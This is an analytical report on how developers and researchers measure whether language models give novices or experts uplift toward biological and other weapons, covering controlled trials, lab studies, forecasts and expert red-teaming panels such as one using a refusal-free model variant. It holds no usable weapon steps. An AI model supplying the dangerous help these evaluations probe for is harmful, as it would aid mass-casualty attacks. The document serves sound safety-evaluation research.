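OpenAI's participants answered questions about five stages of creating a biological threat, and specialists from the company Gryphon Scientific scored the answers from 1 to 10. With GPT-4, average accuracy scores were 0.88 points higher for experts and 0.25 points higher for students. OpenAI called this "at most a mild uplift".

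Neither gain was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of tests it had run. It used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of tests to limit false alarms. OpenAI adds that the difference would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that strict corrections can hide real risks, and want researchers to publish results with and without them. OpenAI largely agrees, noting that common statistical methods are designed to avoid false alarms even though a missed danger may do far more harm.

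An average score may also be the wrong measure, because a plan with one critical gap is of little use. OpenAI therefore counted how many people scored at least 8 out of 10 for accuracy, the level it considered concerning. More people reached that level with GPT-4 on almost every task, but the differences were again not statistically significant. OpenAI admitted that it didn't know how large an increase would be dangerous.

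RAND ran a similar trial in 2023 with 15 teams, some of which had a language model as well as the internet. According to Gupta and colleagues, it found no significant difference in how workable the teams' plans were. Walsh (2024) argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that both RAND and OpenAI may have overstated their results. RAND had concluded that language models do not increase the risk of a biological attack by a non-state actor, although it had tested only planning. This objection is fair, and it applies equally to trials that do find uplift, because a better plan does not necessarily lead to a successful attack.

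Anthropic's 2025 trial found a larger effect. Its participants were contractors from SepalAI and Mercor, and Deloitte graded their plans against a detailed rubric of the key steps. Such trials were still rare. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute listed none for the six other developers it compared, although OpenAI had published one in 2024.

According to Gupta and colleagues' table of earlier studies, people with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the control group, and people with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high. The table gives no raw scores, and the ratios alone aren't enough to judge how worrying the results are. Each group had eight to ten people, so a few unusually good or bad plans could change the ratios noticeably.

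Anthropic released Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of protections than the ASL-2 measures it applied to Sonnet 4. It had not concluded that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, but said in a statement that Epoch AI quotes that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible". This is a sensible use of a small trial, which can show that it isn't safe to rule out a danger even when it can't establish how large the danger is.

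### Novices who could use many models

Participants in earlier trials usually had one model. Zhang and colleagues gave participants several, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and models from Anthropic, so they could compare answers as an attacker might. People with models beat the control group on seven of the eight sets of tasks. The exception was the long task for which everyone had the published paper.

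Four of the tests also had scores from human experts, who could use the internet but not models or colleagues. Novices with models beat the experts on three of the four. They scored 27.7% to the experts' 22.2% on the Virology Capabilities Test, and 41.3% to 31.0% on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which covers practical problems in working with pathogens. The experts scored higher on the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, by 32.5% to 25.3%. On these three tests, novices had up to 90 minutes for each question and experts had 15 to 30, which favours the novices in the comparison.

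The models often did better alone. On the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test they scored 49.2%, nearly twice as much as the novices who were using them, and on LAB-Bench they scored 60.5% to the novices' 42.2%. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend testing the model alone for exactly this comparison, and propose a second ratio for it:

S = (performance of person and model together) / (the better of the two alone)

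An S above 1 means the person and the model do better together than either does alone. On the molecular biology test, S was about 0.5.

Participants lost this much partly because they didn't know when to trust the models. About 83% tried to check the output, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. Those who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. Someone who checks an answer without being able to judge it may replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

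A benchmark score for the model alone therefore overstates what these novices could do with it. But the gap would shrink if people learned to defer to models on questions beyond their own knowledge, or if an agent carried out the whole task, leaving novices no chance to introduce errors. A developer that relies on a trial with today's novices should allow for both possibilities.

On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, the novices with models outscored the best model alone, 27.8% to 21.1%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that going back and forth with a model helps most on open-ended questions. The evidence is thin, because the trial used only 18 of the exam's questions, so 27.8% corresponds to five right answers. The researchers also stopped this part early after a few participants found questions posted in full online.

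The sample is a broader weakness. Ten people did all the written tests, switching between working with and without models. This cancels out differences in ability between them, but the results still depend on how typical those ten were. Some participants had experience testing models or writing prompts, which may have raised the measured uplift. Most people on the written tests were staff paid by the hour with no bonus for good answers, so they had little reason to cheat, but also little reason to push the models as hard as an attacker would.

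Participants were often wrong even when they felt certain. When people with models said they were 100% confident, they were right about 45% of the time, compared with 35% for the control group. At the 45% rate, someone who needed five independent answers and felt certain of each would get all five right about 2% of the time. Models raised both accuracy and confidence, so a novice could still make mistakes without noticing.

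The study's most alarming claim is weaker than it sounds. The study reports that 89.6% of participants had little difficulty obtaining sensitive information despite the models' safeguards, but this figure is the share whose written responses gave no sign of such difficulty, as judged largely by a language model. The same analysis recorded refusals by a model for 22% of control participants, who had no model to use, so its labels can't be very reliable. Many of the questions were also proxies for dangerous work and may not have triggered the safeguards.

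### Making a plan and improving one

Gupta and colleagues wanted to settle before their trial what would count as uplift. Their Threshold Exceedance Criteria specify who may take part, which stages of an attack a plan must cover and what the model must achieve. The scenarios had to involve serious harm, in most cases at least 100 casualties. A model exceeds the threshold only if it meets all four of these conditions:

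- people plan materially better with the model than with public tools
- experts rate at least 10% of its instruction as equal to that of an experienced teacher with a PhD
- it gives practical technical instruction for more than 70% of the plans, as judged by a keyword search
- experts' average estimate of a plan's chance of success exceeds a figure based on past plots

The trial also measured two ways a model can help. One group wrote plans without the model on the first day and revised them with it on the second, another worked without it throughout, and a third had it from the start. Gupta and colleagues use "generative uplift" for the model's help in making a plan, measured by comparing first-day plans written with and without it. They use "revisionist uplift" for its help in improving a plan, measured by comparing the first group's plans before and after revision.

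An improvement counted as material if it was statistically significant after correction, was at least 10% of the scoring scale, and appeared in both comparisons. Meeting these criteria on one of the many measures that experts scored was enough.

The revision comparison would overstate the model's contribution because nobody revised a plan without the model, so any improvement also includes the effect of four more hours' work and a fresh look at the problem. Requiring uplift in both comparisons can understate it, because a model that greatly helps people start from nothing but adds little to a finished plan would not count. That requirement is poorly suited to a test about novices, who may well have no plan to begin with.

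Only the radiological domain showed material uplift. In the table, the estimated chance of delivery is the technical experts' average or the operational experts' average, whichever is lower. For the nuclear domain, it refers to the delivery of material.

| Domain | Material uplift | Expert-level instruction | Estimated chance of delivery | Level set from past cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | no | 69% | 11% | 55% |
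| Biological | no | 19% | 7% | 26% |
| Radiological | yes | 68% | 23% | 7% |
| Nuclear | no | 26% | 8% | 17% |

The chemical and radiological results are the most informative to compare. Experts rated the model's instruction almost equally highly in both domains, but people planned materially better in only one. An evaluator who graded the answers without a control group would have treated the two domains alike. The keyword test did not distinguish them either, because at least 96% of the plans passed it in every domain.

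The model also affected making plans and improving them differently. In chemistry, it improved the operational (non-scientific) side of existing plans but not the technical side. In at least one domain, the two comparisons gave significant results in opposite directions, so a trial with only one of them could have missed either the benefit or the harm.

The levels based on past cases are harder to defend. The radiological level is 7% because three of 42 known plots reached the stage of use. A plan with an estimated 23% chance therefore passes in that domain but would fail in the chemical and biological domains. This condition also has no control group, so it can't show what the model added.

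Gupta and colleagues do not name the model, but it is probably Amazon's Nova 2.0 Lite. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial by Nemesys Insights that also found uplift in the radiological domain and placed the other three domains below the threshold. The paper reports nearly 800 participants rather than 527, perhaps because the lower figure includes only usable results.

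If it is the same trial, the reassuring results call for some caution. Krishna and colleagues write that the findings in the other three domains confirm that Amazon's safety systems work, which suggests that participants used a model with its safeguards on. Refusals would then partly explain the low uplift, so it couldn't show that the model lacked the ability. Nova 2.0 Lite also scored only 29% on the Virology Capabilities Test, compared with the 52% that GPT-5.5 later achieved, so a stronger model might well have given more help.

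Amazon responded to the radiological finding with further safety training, stronger filters and more monitoring. Gupta and colleagues report that the model no longer exceeded the criteria when they retested it. The retest is good evidence that the new safeguards reduced the help people got, but it provides little evidence about how much help they could get if the safeguards failed.

### Where the usual assumptions fail

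Randomised trials come from medicine, where a drug stays the same throughout the trial and the control group can't easily get hold of it. Language models can change during a trial, and the control group can easily get access to them. Paskov and colleagues conducted interviews in July and August 2025 that covered 16 trials with a median of 110 participants. Seven of the trials concerned misuse. Only one interviewee worked at an AI company, so the study mainly reflects the views of people at universities and research institutes.

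They group the difficulties into nine categories and consider only one specific to language models: the model can change during the trial without anyone telling the researchers. One interviewee described a model that began to refuse more often after an update, although its name stayed the same. If all participants receive the update at the same time, the comparison between groups is still fair, but it measures the effect of a changing product. If only some receive it, the comparison may be wrong. Developers could prevent this by keeping a fixed version available until the trial ends.

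Cheating by the control group is a familiar problem in trials, and it is much worse here because anyone with a phone can open a chatbot. Suppose that 10% of people succeed without the model and 40% with it. If a fifth of the control group secretly uses the model, that group's success rate rises to 16%. The measured difference then falls from 30 percentage points to 24, and the ratio falls from 4 to 2.5. The measured effect also shrinks when people who have the model don't use it, as happened with some of OpenAI's participants.

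To limit cheating, researchers can lend participants restricted laptops or monitor their use of models. They can also offer an amnesty afterwards, so that people are more willing to admit to cheating and the researchers can exclude their results. Incentives are harder to get right, because paying people for success makes them try harder, as a real attacker would, but also gives the control group a reason to cheat.

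Researchers can't hide from participants whether they have a chatbot. Participants who expect it to help may work harder or give up less easily, and researchers can't separate this effect from the quality of the chatbot's answers. The effect distorts a measurement of the model's ability, but it belongs in an estimate of how much a chatbot helps attackers, since they can gain confidence from it too.

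A trial also covers only one or a few routes to the harm, because participants need a definite task. One interviewee warned that finding no uplift on one route doesn't rule out uplift on others. This seriously limits what a reassuring result can show, since an attacker can choose the route where the model helps most.

The results also go out of date quickly. Another trial with the same people six months later might give a different result because they had become more used to models. The interviewee who raised the problem of routes wanted researchers to distinguish how well people use a model now from how well they would use it a few years after its release. A single trial measures only current use, but before developers release a model whose weights anyone can download, they need to know how well people would use it in later years.

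Researchers have to recruit new people each time they repeat a trial, so they cannot simply rerun it for each new model as they can with a benchmark. METR (2026) notes that a rigorous trial can take many weeks, while companies typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. Four new frontier models came out during one laboratory trial.

Vaccaro and colleagues propose predicting uplift from benchmark scores instead, with an equation of the form

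U = β₁B₁ + β₂B₂ + ... + βₙBₙ

where each B is a model's score on a benchmark and each β, estimated from earlier trials, is how much that benchmark matters. Evaluators would then run a new trial only as a spot check or when the predicted uplift crossed a limit. The idea is attractive, but it needs many trials that use the same tasks and similar people with different models. The existing ones differ in nearly all of these, and Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that uplift also depends on something no benchmark of the model alone can measure, which is how well people use it.

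## Trials with people in the laboratory

Someone with a good plan may still be unable to carry it out, so laboratory trials give people equipment and a harmless biological task, then count how many succeed with and without a model. Few trials exist because they are slow and expensive. The largest public one took place in the summer of 2025, when Active Site, a research non-profit, had 153 novices work in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for eight weeks. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants with AI models completed the main sequence of tasks no more often than those without them. The result surprised most of the experts who had tried to predict it.

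### Eight weeks of laboratory work

People with more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques could not take part. Most participants (81%) were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. Their experience was therefore near the lower end of the range that concerns developers.

An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and AI models, and 76 to use the internet alone. The first group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and received new ones, including GPT-5, as they came out. The models' safety filters were off. Even without them, the models could have refused requests, but this was unlikely because the tasks were harmless.

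Firewalls blocked the control group's access to chatbots and to AI summaries in search results. Both groups could read online forums but couldn't post, email or message anyone for help. Four people in the control group admitted occasionally using AI tools, and leaving them out didn't change any conclusion. Everyone had four hours of training in using models before being randomly assigned to a group.

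The five tasks were measuring out small volumes of liquid, keeping human cells alive over several generations, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring an amount of RNA. The middle three formed the "core sequence", a stand-in for the main work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions. They had to choose supplies from a list that included irrelevant ones, and could try each task as often as they liked.

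Participants knew which group they were in, but the scientists assessing their work did not. Two couriers collected samples labelled with secret codes and mixed the groups together before assessment. The researchers registered their main outcome before the trial began and their full statistical plan before they learned who had been in which group, so they could not pick the most striking outcome afterwards. After the trial, they lowered the pass mark for virus production to match what their own staff could achieve with the supplies provided. This probably didn't bias the comparison, because they still didn't know which group the change would favour.

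### Completion and progress

Four of the 77 people with access to models (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without access (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). On most of the separate tasks, the results leaned in favor of the group with models.

| Task | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 82% | 78% |
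| Keeping cells alive | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a virus | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. Cell culture, the task of keeping cells alive, came closest, and people with models also succeeded at it about six days earlier. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80% of those with models succeeded at cell culture, compared with 63% of those without, and this difference was significant. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the researchers compared the groups on several tasks without adjusting for the number of tests, and people who stay to the end of a trial are no longer a random sample.

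Hong and colleagues also divided the tasks into smaller steps. The group with models was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps they tracked. These results are not independent, since a group that is ahead early in a task will usually still be ahead later. But they suggest that models helped people start and make progress, even if few finished.

So few people completed the sequence that the researchers ran an analysis they had not planned. It pooled all five tasks and assumed that the models' effects on them were related but not identical, so that plentiful results on one task could inform the estimate for another. The estimated chance of success on a typical task was 1.42 times as high with models as without them, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. For the core sequence, it was 1.32 times as high, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

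Pooling is a reasonable way to get more out of the data, but the estimate depends on the tasks being similar. If models help people keep cells alive but don't help with DNA assembly, a pooled estimate overstates their value for assembly. The intervals still range from a moderate hindrance to more than a doubling.

### What a trial of this size could detect

The power of a trial is the chance that it will give a statistically significant result if an effect of a certain size is real. The planners wanted 90% power. From pilot simulations, they assumed that 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the group with models would complete the core sequence. If p₀ and p₁ are the two success rates, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

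n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

The value 1.645 limits false positives to 5% in a one-sided test for improvement, and 1.282 gives 90% power. With the planners' rates, the formula gives 72, close to their figure of about 75.

DNA assembly and virus production were far harder than the researchers expected. The simulations predicted that 53% of the control group would succeed at cell culture, 58.5% at DNA assembly and 42% at virus production. The cell culture prediction was nearly right, but only 18% managed the assembly and 12% produced the virus.

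With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Doubling the odds of success would raise the completion rate from 6.6% (five people) to about 12% (nine or ten people). Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had about a 36% chance of detecting this. It had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds, which would raise the rate to about 17%. By the formula above, a 90% chance of detecting a doubling would require about 450 people in each group, six times as many as the trial had.

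The result is much stronger evidence against a large effect than against a modest one. If 27% of people with models could complete the sequence, as the typical forecaster expected, only about one trial in a million would produce four or fewer successes among 77 people. The top of the confidence interval, 2.62 times the control group's rate, corresponds to a completion rate of about 17%. A large improvement is therefore very unlikely for novices like these with mid-2025 models and eight weeks to work. The trial can't distinguish between modest help, no help and some harm.

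Whether that is reassuring depends on how much uplift would be dangerous. Vaccaro and colleagues gave a fivefold increase as an example of the smallest effect worth worrying about. The interval excludes a fivefold increase by a wide margin, but it doesn't exclude a doubling. The researchers hadn't set such a limit before the trial, so a developer who cites the trial as evidence of safety would have to justify one.

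Small gains could also add up over a longer project. If a model multiplied the chance of success by 1.42 at each of five independent stages, it would multiply the chance of completing all five by 5.8. The trial showed no sign of this, as the estimate for the whole core sequence was slightly lower than the one for a typical task. One likely reason is that the stages aren't independent. If success at each core task had been unrelated to success at the others, only about 1% of the control group would have completed all three. The actual figure was 6.6%, so the same able people tended to succeed repeatedly.

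### What the forecasters expected

*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a survey of 77 people who predicted the result before it was known. Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate predictions. The table gives the median forecasts for completing the core sequence.

| | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
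| 30 superforecasters | 16% | 8% |
| 17 virologists | 40% | 30% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 27% | 12% |
| Actual result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The virologists made the least accurate forecasts, although they knew the work best. They greatly overestimated what beginners could do even without a model, perhaps because skilled people forget how hard the basics once were. The groups of forecasters were small, so their ranking by accuracy is uncertain.

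Learning the result changed the forecasters' views only slightly. Of the 65 who answered a second survey, 26 lowered their estimate of the chance of a very large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. A small change seems right, because the trial measured only one of several obstacles and the estimates must depend mostly on other factors, such as how many people would try to cause an outbreak.

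### Why benchmark scores promised more

The models in the trial included o3, which had outscored 94% of virologists on written laboratory problems. In the computer-based trial by Zhang and colleagues, models from the same period roughly quadrupled novices' odds of a correct answer. Little of this carried over to the laboratory. There are several explanations, and they have different implications for later models.

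The most popular explanation is that laboratory work depends on physical skill, which text can't teach. The participants' opinions lend this some support, since both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Watching a procedure probably teaches more than reading about it.

But the results for individual tasks don't fit this explanation well. Models seemed to help most with cell culture, which depends on sterile technique and the ability to recognize healthy cells. More than half of the control group also managed it without a teacher or a model. The group with models did worse than the control group only on DNA assembly, which begins with planning on a computer, where a model ought to be useful.

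In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a joint project of SecureBio and RAND, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) went back to the participants' notebooks and conversations to find out what had gone wrong. They concentrated on the planning for DNA assembly, in which participants had to choose the right components from a set before doing any physical work. In the original trial, 56 of the 60 people with models who requested materials were counted as having chosen correctly. Only 12 of those 56 went on to succeed, which made the physical work look like the main obstacle.

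The notebooks showed that many of the 56 had requested several components, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. In their last attempts, 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination and another four used an unsuitable method. That left 29 people whose physical work could have succeeded. Twelve of them did succeed, a rate of 41%, about twice the 21% from the original count.

The 41% may be too high as an estimate of physical skill in general, because people who planned well may also have been better at lab work. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that those who chose wrongly might have failed later anyway. Even so, roughly half of the people who requested materials had no chance of success when they started their last attempt, whatever their manual skill. In the conversations, models often gave wrong advice at this stage.

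This makes the trial less reassuring about newer models. Developers can fix wrong advice, whereas physical skill would remain an obstacle however good the advice became. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered most, and they expect that future trials could show more uplift.

Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), also at SecureBio, go further in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*. They draw on about 60 years of collective laboratory experience to argue that biosecurity professionals risk relying too much on attackers' inexperience. The trial supports them on cell culture. Their experience is less of an advantage on the general question, since the virologists badly misjudged novices. Also, only about one person in 17 completed the core sequence, even with a fully equipped laboratory.

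Novices also have trouble judging what a model tells them, as they did in the computer-based trial. In the DNA task, people with models made their first request for materials sooner than the control group, but they didn't reach a correct request any more often. Confident advice seems to have led them to act sooner without helping them judge whether they were on the right track. Between the second and eighth weeks, they became less convinced that the models were helping, while the control group became more convinced that a model would have helped them.

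People may also have used the models badly. Participants sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but some hardly used the models at all, and 40% never uploaded an image, although a photograph is often the easiest way to show what has gone wrong. The 40% may be somewhat too high because it covers only OpenAI's and Google's models. The data from Claude didn't include uploaded files, so anyone who sent images only to Claude would be counted as never having sent one.

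In cell culture, neither the amount of model use nor the number of images predicted success, although the heaviest users should have done best if poor use were the main problem. This suggests that getting people to use the models more would not have changed the result much. The evidence is not conclusive, because people who are struggling have more reason to ask for help, which could hide a real benefit.

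Benchmarks may also overstate how much a model would help in practice, because experts have already identified and described the problems in the questions. In the trial, novices had to identify and describe the problems themselves, then carry out the answers over several days.

### Why the result is not a worst case

Hong and colleagues think that benchmarks may have overestimated how much the models help untrained people, and that their own trial may have underestimated what more proficient novices could do. They warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. Specialist biological models have improved since the trial, people are becoming more familiar with AI, and other companies can build tools that make a model easier to use.

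The conditions also differed from those of a real attempt. Participants worked for up to 156 hours and could not study at home or ask anyone for advice. Someone with more time and fewer rules might do better, with or without a model. But the trial provided the laboratory, equipment and supplies, so participants never faced some of the largest obstacles. They also worked on simplified, separate tasks and never had to combine them into a whole project. The completion rates therefore don't measure a novice's chance of succeeding alone.

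An attacker might also avoid the physical work. *From Protocol to Pipette* points out that a novice could use AI to design an experiment and have trained staff or an automated laboratory carry it out. This would remove most of the manual difficulty and make the results of computer-based trials more relevant than those of laboratory trials. The commentary calls for a controlled test of the whole process. Such a test would also have to include commercial laboratories' checks on their customers, or it would overstate the risk.

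### The Los Alamos pilot

Earlier laboratory studies were much smaller. Anthropic's pilot had eight participants, and Hong and colleagues mention only a few other studies, all small or short, including work by the UK's AI Security Institute. The most fully documented study comes from Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government laboratory. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), ten employees with no laboratory experience spent about three days getting bacteria to produce a harmless protein. Five used OpenAI's o1 and the internet, and five used only the internet.

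On the first attempt, three of the five people with o1 finished, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt, the totals rose to four and three. A final laboratory test confirmed that three people with o1 and two without it had made the protein.

These numbers are too small to show whether the model helped. Even if it made no difference, a gap of three to one or larger in its favour would appear by chance about a quarter of the time. An expert also helped anyone who got stuck, so that the researchers could see how people coped with the later stages. This help may have reduced the difference between the groups, and it means the success rates don't describe novices working alone.

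The researchers' observations were the more useful part of the pilot. In early sessions, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak, and it repeatedly told them to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. Switching to o1 seemed to solve this problem, but its answers were often so long that volunteers lost time reading them. A written test of biological knowledge would probably have missed both problems.

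Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that uplift studies should describe how people succeed and fail instead of relying on tests of statistical significance. This is sensible with five people in each group, because only a difference about as large as five successes to one would be significant. It is less convincing for larger trials, because a developer has to decide whether uplift has passed some limit, and a description of people's mistakes doesn't provide a number to compare with that limit. The best trials would include both statistical tests and descriptions. For example, Active Site's notebooks and transcripts later showed wrong choices that could not be seen in the completion rates.

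They also recommend tasks that few people can complete without a model, so that there is room for improvement. The Active Site trial shows that such tasks can be too hard. When hardly anyone succeeds in either group, a trial needs hundreds more people to detect the same change in the odds. A better remedy, which Romero-Severson and colleagues also propose, is to divide the work into parts that everyone attempts, whether or not they passed the previous one. In the Active Site trial, people could try to produce a virus only after they had succeeded at cell culture, so nearly half of the control group never attempted it.

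### Fitting trials around releases

Luca Righetti, one of the Active Site trial's senior authors, draws lessons from it in an essay for METR, where he works. Such trials take too long to fit between finishing a model and releasing it, so he proposes running them separately from releases, about every six months, with several models at a time. Developers would still test each new model on benchmarks, and the trials would show how far to trust those benchmarks.

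Righetti limits this proposal to releases that a company can partly reverse. If a trial finds a problem with a model that runs on the company's own servers, the company can tighten its safeguards. A few months of higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely. Developers of open-weight models would need the evidence before release.

Even if trials ran twice a year, there would still be a delay before the results came out. Active Site's participants finished in August 2025 and the paper appeared in February 2026, by which time newer models had replaced the ones they had used. Righetti thinks future trials can move faster now that researchers have learned how to run them. Publishing the main success rates quickly and the slower analysis of transcripts later would help.

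The trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant. Righetti estimates that the Virology Capabilities Test cost $0.4 million to create and LAB-Bench $2.9 million, so the trial's cost was not unusual. Evaluators can rerun a benchmark on later models for very little, but models now beat most new benchmarks within months, which limits this saving.

He considers staffing a bigger problem than money, especially finding people who can manage the practical side. The trial took four people more than a year of dedicated work, which included designing and piloting the tasks, getting ethical approval and recruiting participants. He suggests building permanent teams, with funding pooled between companies or help from government institutes.

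Righetti adds that giving participants another model costs little once they have been recruited. This is true if everyone can use all the models, as in the Active Site trial, but the result then applies to the models as a set. To learn whether one model gives more uplift than another, researchers would need a separate group for each, and the power calculation above shows how quickly the number of participants grows. If costs rose in proportion to the number of participants, a 900-person trial would cost about $11 million. The actual cost should be lower, since some of the design work doesn't depend on the trial's size.

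Regular trials would also show whether the 2025 result still holds. After seeing that result, the forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues expected little change at first. They predicted that 7% of people with models would complete the core sequence in a repeat in 2026, rising to 11% in 2030. These predictions may be too low if wrong advice held people back as much as the later analysis suggests. If a repeat found a completion rate of 25% with models and 5% without, the forecasters' median estimate of the probability of a very large outbreak in 2028 would rise to 0.7%.

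### Help for novices and help for experts

These laboratory trials all recruited novices, but there is a good case that help to experts matters more. Someone with training can already do most of the work and may be held up by only one or two knowledge gaps. They can ask precise questions and recognise a bad answer, so they are likely to benefit from a new model well before a beginner. By the time a trial finds clear uplift for novices, experts may have had dangerous help for a long time. History also supports the concern, since people with graduate degrees led the weapons programmes of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo.

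The case for studying novices rests mainly on their numbers. The harm that a model adds through any group depends on

number of people × share who would try × rise in their chance of success

Suppose there are 1,000 novices for every expert, and the same tiny share of each group would try. If a model raises an expert's chance of success from 10% to 15% and a novice's from 0.001% to 0.01%, the expert gains 5 percentage points and the 1,000 novices together gain 9 (0.009 each), so the novices add more risk. If a novice's chance rises only to 0.005%, the novices' combined gain is 4 points and the experts add more. Nobody knows the real numbers well enough to say which case applies, and an expert who succeeds might also do far more damage.

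The two concerns also need different trials, as developers' separate thresholds for novices and experts imply. A low result for novices is little evidence of whether a model could help a specialist team with something new. Righetti, who accepts that the Active Site trial directly addressed only one kind of threat, wants researchers to start piloting trials with experts now. He expects these to be much harder because experts are difficult to recruit, success is hard to define when the research is new, and work with possible dangerous uses needs closer oversight.

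Experts also differ from one another far more than beginners do, which makes small groups difficult to compare. One solution is to have each expert do two similar tasks in random order, one with the model and one without. Each person then serves as their own control, so the trial needs fewer participants. The design works only if the two tasks are equally hard and experts who use the model first don't apply what they learned from it to the second task.

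## Finding and using domain experts

Domain experts affect the results of an uplift evaluation even when they are not participants in it. They tell evaluators what would stop an attacker, write the questions, provide baseline scores to compare models with, question models by hand and grade open-ended answers. Few people are qualified to do any of these jobs, and someone who does one well may do another badly.

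### What each job requires

Identifying the real obstacles takes knowledge of both the science and the attackers. A biologist knows which experiments tend to fail, but may have little idea how the police would notice someone buying the equipment. Anthropic points out that governments know more than companies about potential attackers' plans and intentions. Scientists can also misjudge what beginners find hard, as virologists did when they forecast the Active Site trial. If evaluators pick the wrong obstacle, they learn little even from well-written questions about it.

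Question writers need practical experience. They also need people from other laboratories to check their work, because someone who has spent a career in one laboratory may mistake its habits for the only correct method. Expert panels identified the topics for two of SecureBio's tests, on molecular biology and on human pathogens. Using a panel makes the choice of topics depend less on one person's opinion, but its members need expertise in the subject being tested.

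An expert baseline depends on matching people to questions, because scientists working outside their specialities will score badly and make the model look stronger than it is. Luck also affects scores more when each person answers only a few questions. On World-Class Biology, GPT-5.5 outscored every expert except one, who had answered just two questions. An expert who would get 30% of such questions right over a long test, with no partial credit, would have a 9% chance of getting two out of two. Among 20 such experts answering two questions each, there would be an 85% chance that at least one got both right. SecureBio had expert scores for only three of the nine tasks in ABLE, its protein-design test, so on the other six it could compare GPT-5.5 only with other models.

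Someone who questions a model by hand has to know what to ask next and recognise when an answer is wrong. Grading takes the same knowledge, and the patience to apply one standard to hundreds of answers. A grader who lacks the knowledge is likely to reward fluent, thorough writing and miss the single mistake that would ruin the work, which makes a weak model look dangerous. The grader may also underrate a model by not seeing why a short, odd-looking suggestion is valuable.

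### Two exercises with very small panels

In April 2026, three of SecureBio's own staff spent about 22 hours in total in open-ended conversation with two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5. All three have PhDs, with a combined 36 years of practical work in virology and microbiology. They examined how willing the model was to answer risky questions and how much it knew about dual-use topics. If they divided their time equally, each person spent less than four hours on each version.

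Their expertise was useful in ways a fixed test would not have been. One expert could compare the model's proposals with an unpublished study. In another case, the model misread a scientific paper and repeated the misreading under further questioning, until the expert pointed out the error. A novice would probably have believed the model. The episode also suggests that the panel could catch such mistakes only on subjects its members knew well.

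OpenAI had a narrower aim in its exercise with GPT-6.2 Astra. Two pandemic specialists played an unskilled attacker, using short, open-ended prompts to see whether a refusal-free variant would give them sensitive, non-public information about existing or new biological threats. Turner records that they worked in a secure environment and shared no details outside the testing group. OpenAI published only their overall verdict, that the model "shows weakness in our tests of open-ended biological threat ideation".

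Using specialists to play an unskilled attacker makes sense here, because a real novice couldn't tell a promising idea from a useless one. But the verdict of "weakness" is hard to interpret, since OpenAI's published description doesn't give the number of hours, a scoring method or a comparison with people. Most scientists might also do badly if asked to invent something new from a one-line prompt, in which case the verdict would reflect the difficulty of the task as much as the model's ability.

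Both panels were also too small to rule much out. Suppose that a share q of comparable experts would find a dangerous ability in the model if they looked for it. The chance that all n members of a panel miss it is

(1 − q)ⁿ

If 78% of experts would find a dangerous ability, a panel of two would still miss it about 5% of the time. A panel of three would miss it as often if 63% of experts would find it, and a panel of 30 if about 10% would. These figures treat the panel as a random sample, which is too pessimistic if the developer has recruited unusually good people. Even so, two experts may find little when most of their colleagues would find something. Anthropic relied partly on small panels when it judged, "with some uncertainty", that Claude Mythos 5.1 falls short of CB-2 (*System Card*, 2026).

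### Findings too sensitive to publish

OpenAI withheld the specific findings because publishing them could draw attention to harmful biological ideas. This is a good reason, since a novel idea for an attack might be more dangerous than any answer to a test question. Someone who reads the idea no longer has to come up with it themselves.

Secrecy limits what the public can read, and it also makes experts' mistakes harder to correct. Scientists usually find out that an idea is wrong by showing it to other scientists, but members of a closed group can't show theirs to anyone outside it. If two experts wrongly dismiss a suggestion from the model, nobody else will correct them, and if they take a bad suggestion seriously, the developer may restrict a model unnecessarily.

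Developers can publish how many experts took part, which fields they came from, how long they worked, which version of the model they had and what rating scale they used. They can also have the experts write down beforehand what they would count as a worrying result. Neither step gives attackers ideas, and readers could then tell a serious search from a brief one. A second group of experts, working under the same security, could check the findings by repeating the exercise and comparing conclusions.

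### How far expert graders agree

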